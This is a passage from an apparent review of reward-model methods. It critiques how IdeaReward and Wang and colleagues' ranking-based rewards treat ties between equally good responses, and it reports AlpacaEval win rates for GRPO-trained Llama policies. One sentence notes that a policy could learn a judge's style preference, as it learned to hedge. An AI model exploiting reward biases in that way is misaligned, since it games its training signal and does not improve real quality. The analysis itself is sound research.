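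Other researchers treat ties as a fault. *IdeaReward* (2026), a benchmark and a set of reward models for research ideas, counts fewer ties as better. Language models that gave whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40% of pairs, while its own reward models tied on about 1% or less. A low tie rate is desirable if one idea in each pair is better, but the rate alone cannot show whether differences in a reward model's scores reflect real differences in quality. Testing that requires pairs known to be equally good.

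### Rewards from rankings

Ranking-based reward construction is nearly the opposite of clustering. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that reads two responses and writes a judgement of which is better. Earlier methods turned the model's probability of choosing a response into a score. But if the model reasons before it answers, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how much better one response is.

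The researchers therefore use only the model's choices. In self-competitive ranking, the model compares every pair of the policy's responses to a prompt, and each response earns 0.1 points per win. With eight responses, this takes 28 comparisons. In anchor-guided ranking, the model compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses, called anchors, and the response earns 0.1 points for each anchor it beats. In both methods, the model can judge each pair several times and decide by majority vote.

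The judge cannot declare a tie, but counting wins could still produce equal rewards. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each has one win, which may well mean the three are about equally good. The full version of self-competitive ranking treats such a circle as an error. It accepts the clearest majorities first and discards any result that would complete a circle, until all the responses are in a single order. If a vote is evenly split, the response listed first wins.

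Eight responses therefore always get the rewards 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.7. If all eight are equally good, specificity is zero at any tolerance below 0.1. GRPO then gives the top response an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53, just as it would if they differed greatly in quality. This conflicts with the researchers' own requirement that differences in reward be proportional to differences in quality.

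Random choices between equal responses would mostly cancel out over many prompts. The researchers also put the two responses in random order for each comparison, so a preference for the first or second position should not favour either response. But a consistent preference for a style would not cancel out, and the policy could learn it just as it learned to hedge.

Anchor-guided ranking allows ties, since two responses get the same reward if they beat the same number of anchors. A split vote against an anchor counts as a win for the policy's response. Two responses can tie when they are equally good, but also when both are better than every anchor. Ties of the second kind should become more common as the policy improves, because the anchors come from a fixed reference policy.

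Both versions worked well. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policy that reasons before answering, trained with GRPO and 8-billion-parameter reward models.

| Source of the reward | One vote | Eight votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model with a single score | 33.2% | – |
| Judge's probability | 35.8% | – |
| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7% | 40.0% |
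| Anchor-guided ranking | 39.4% | 41.3% |

The extra comparisons do not explain the whole gain. In a test with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the same number of judgements for each method, self-competitive ranking gave a win rate of 36.4% and anchor-guided ranking gave 35.8%, compared with 32.8% for the judge's probability.

Forcing the responses into a single order did not lower the win rate. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that resolves circular preferences, the win rate fell by 0.6 points with the smaller reward model and 1.9 points with the larger one. That step also corrects real mistakes by the judge, so the result does not show that separating equal responses is harmless. Wang and colleagues did not measure specificity, allow the judge to declare a tie, or compare their method with reward clustering, although both methods were used to train the same base model with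 GRPO.
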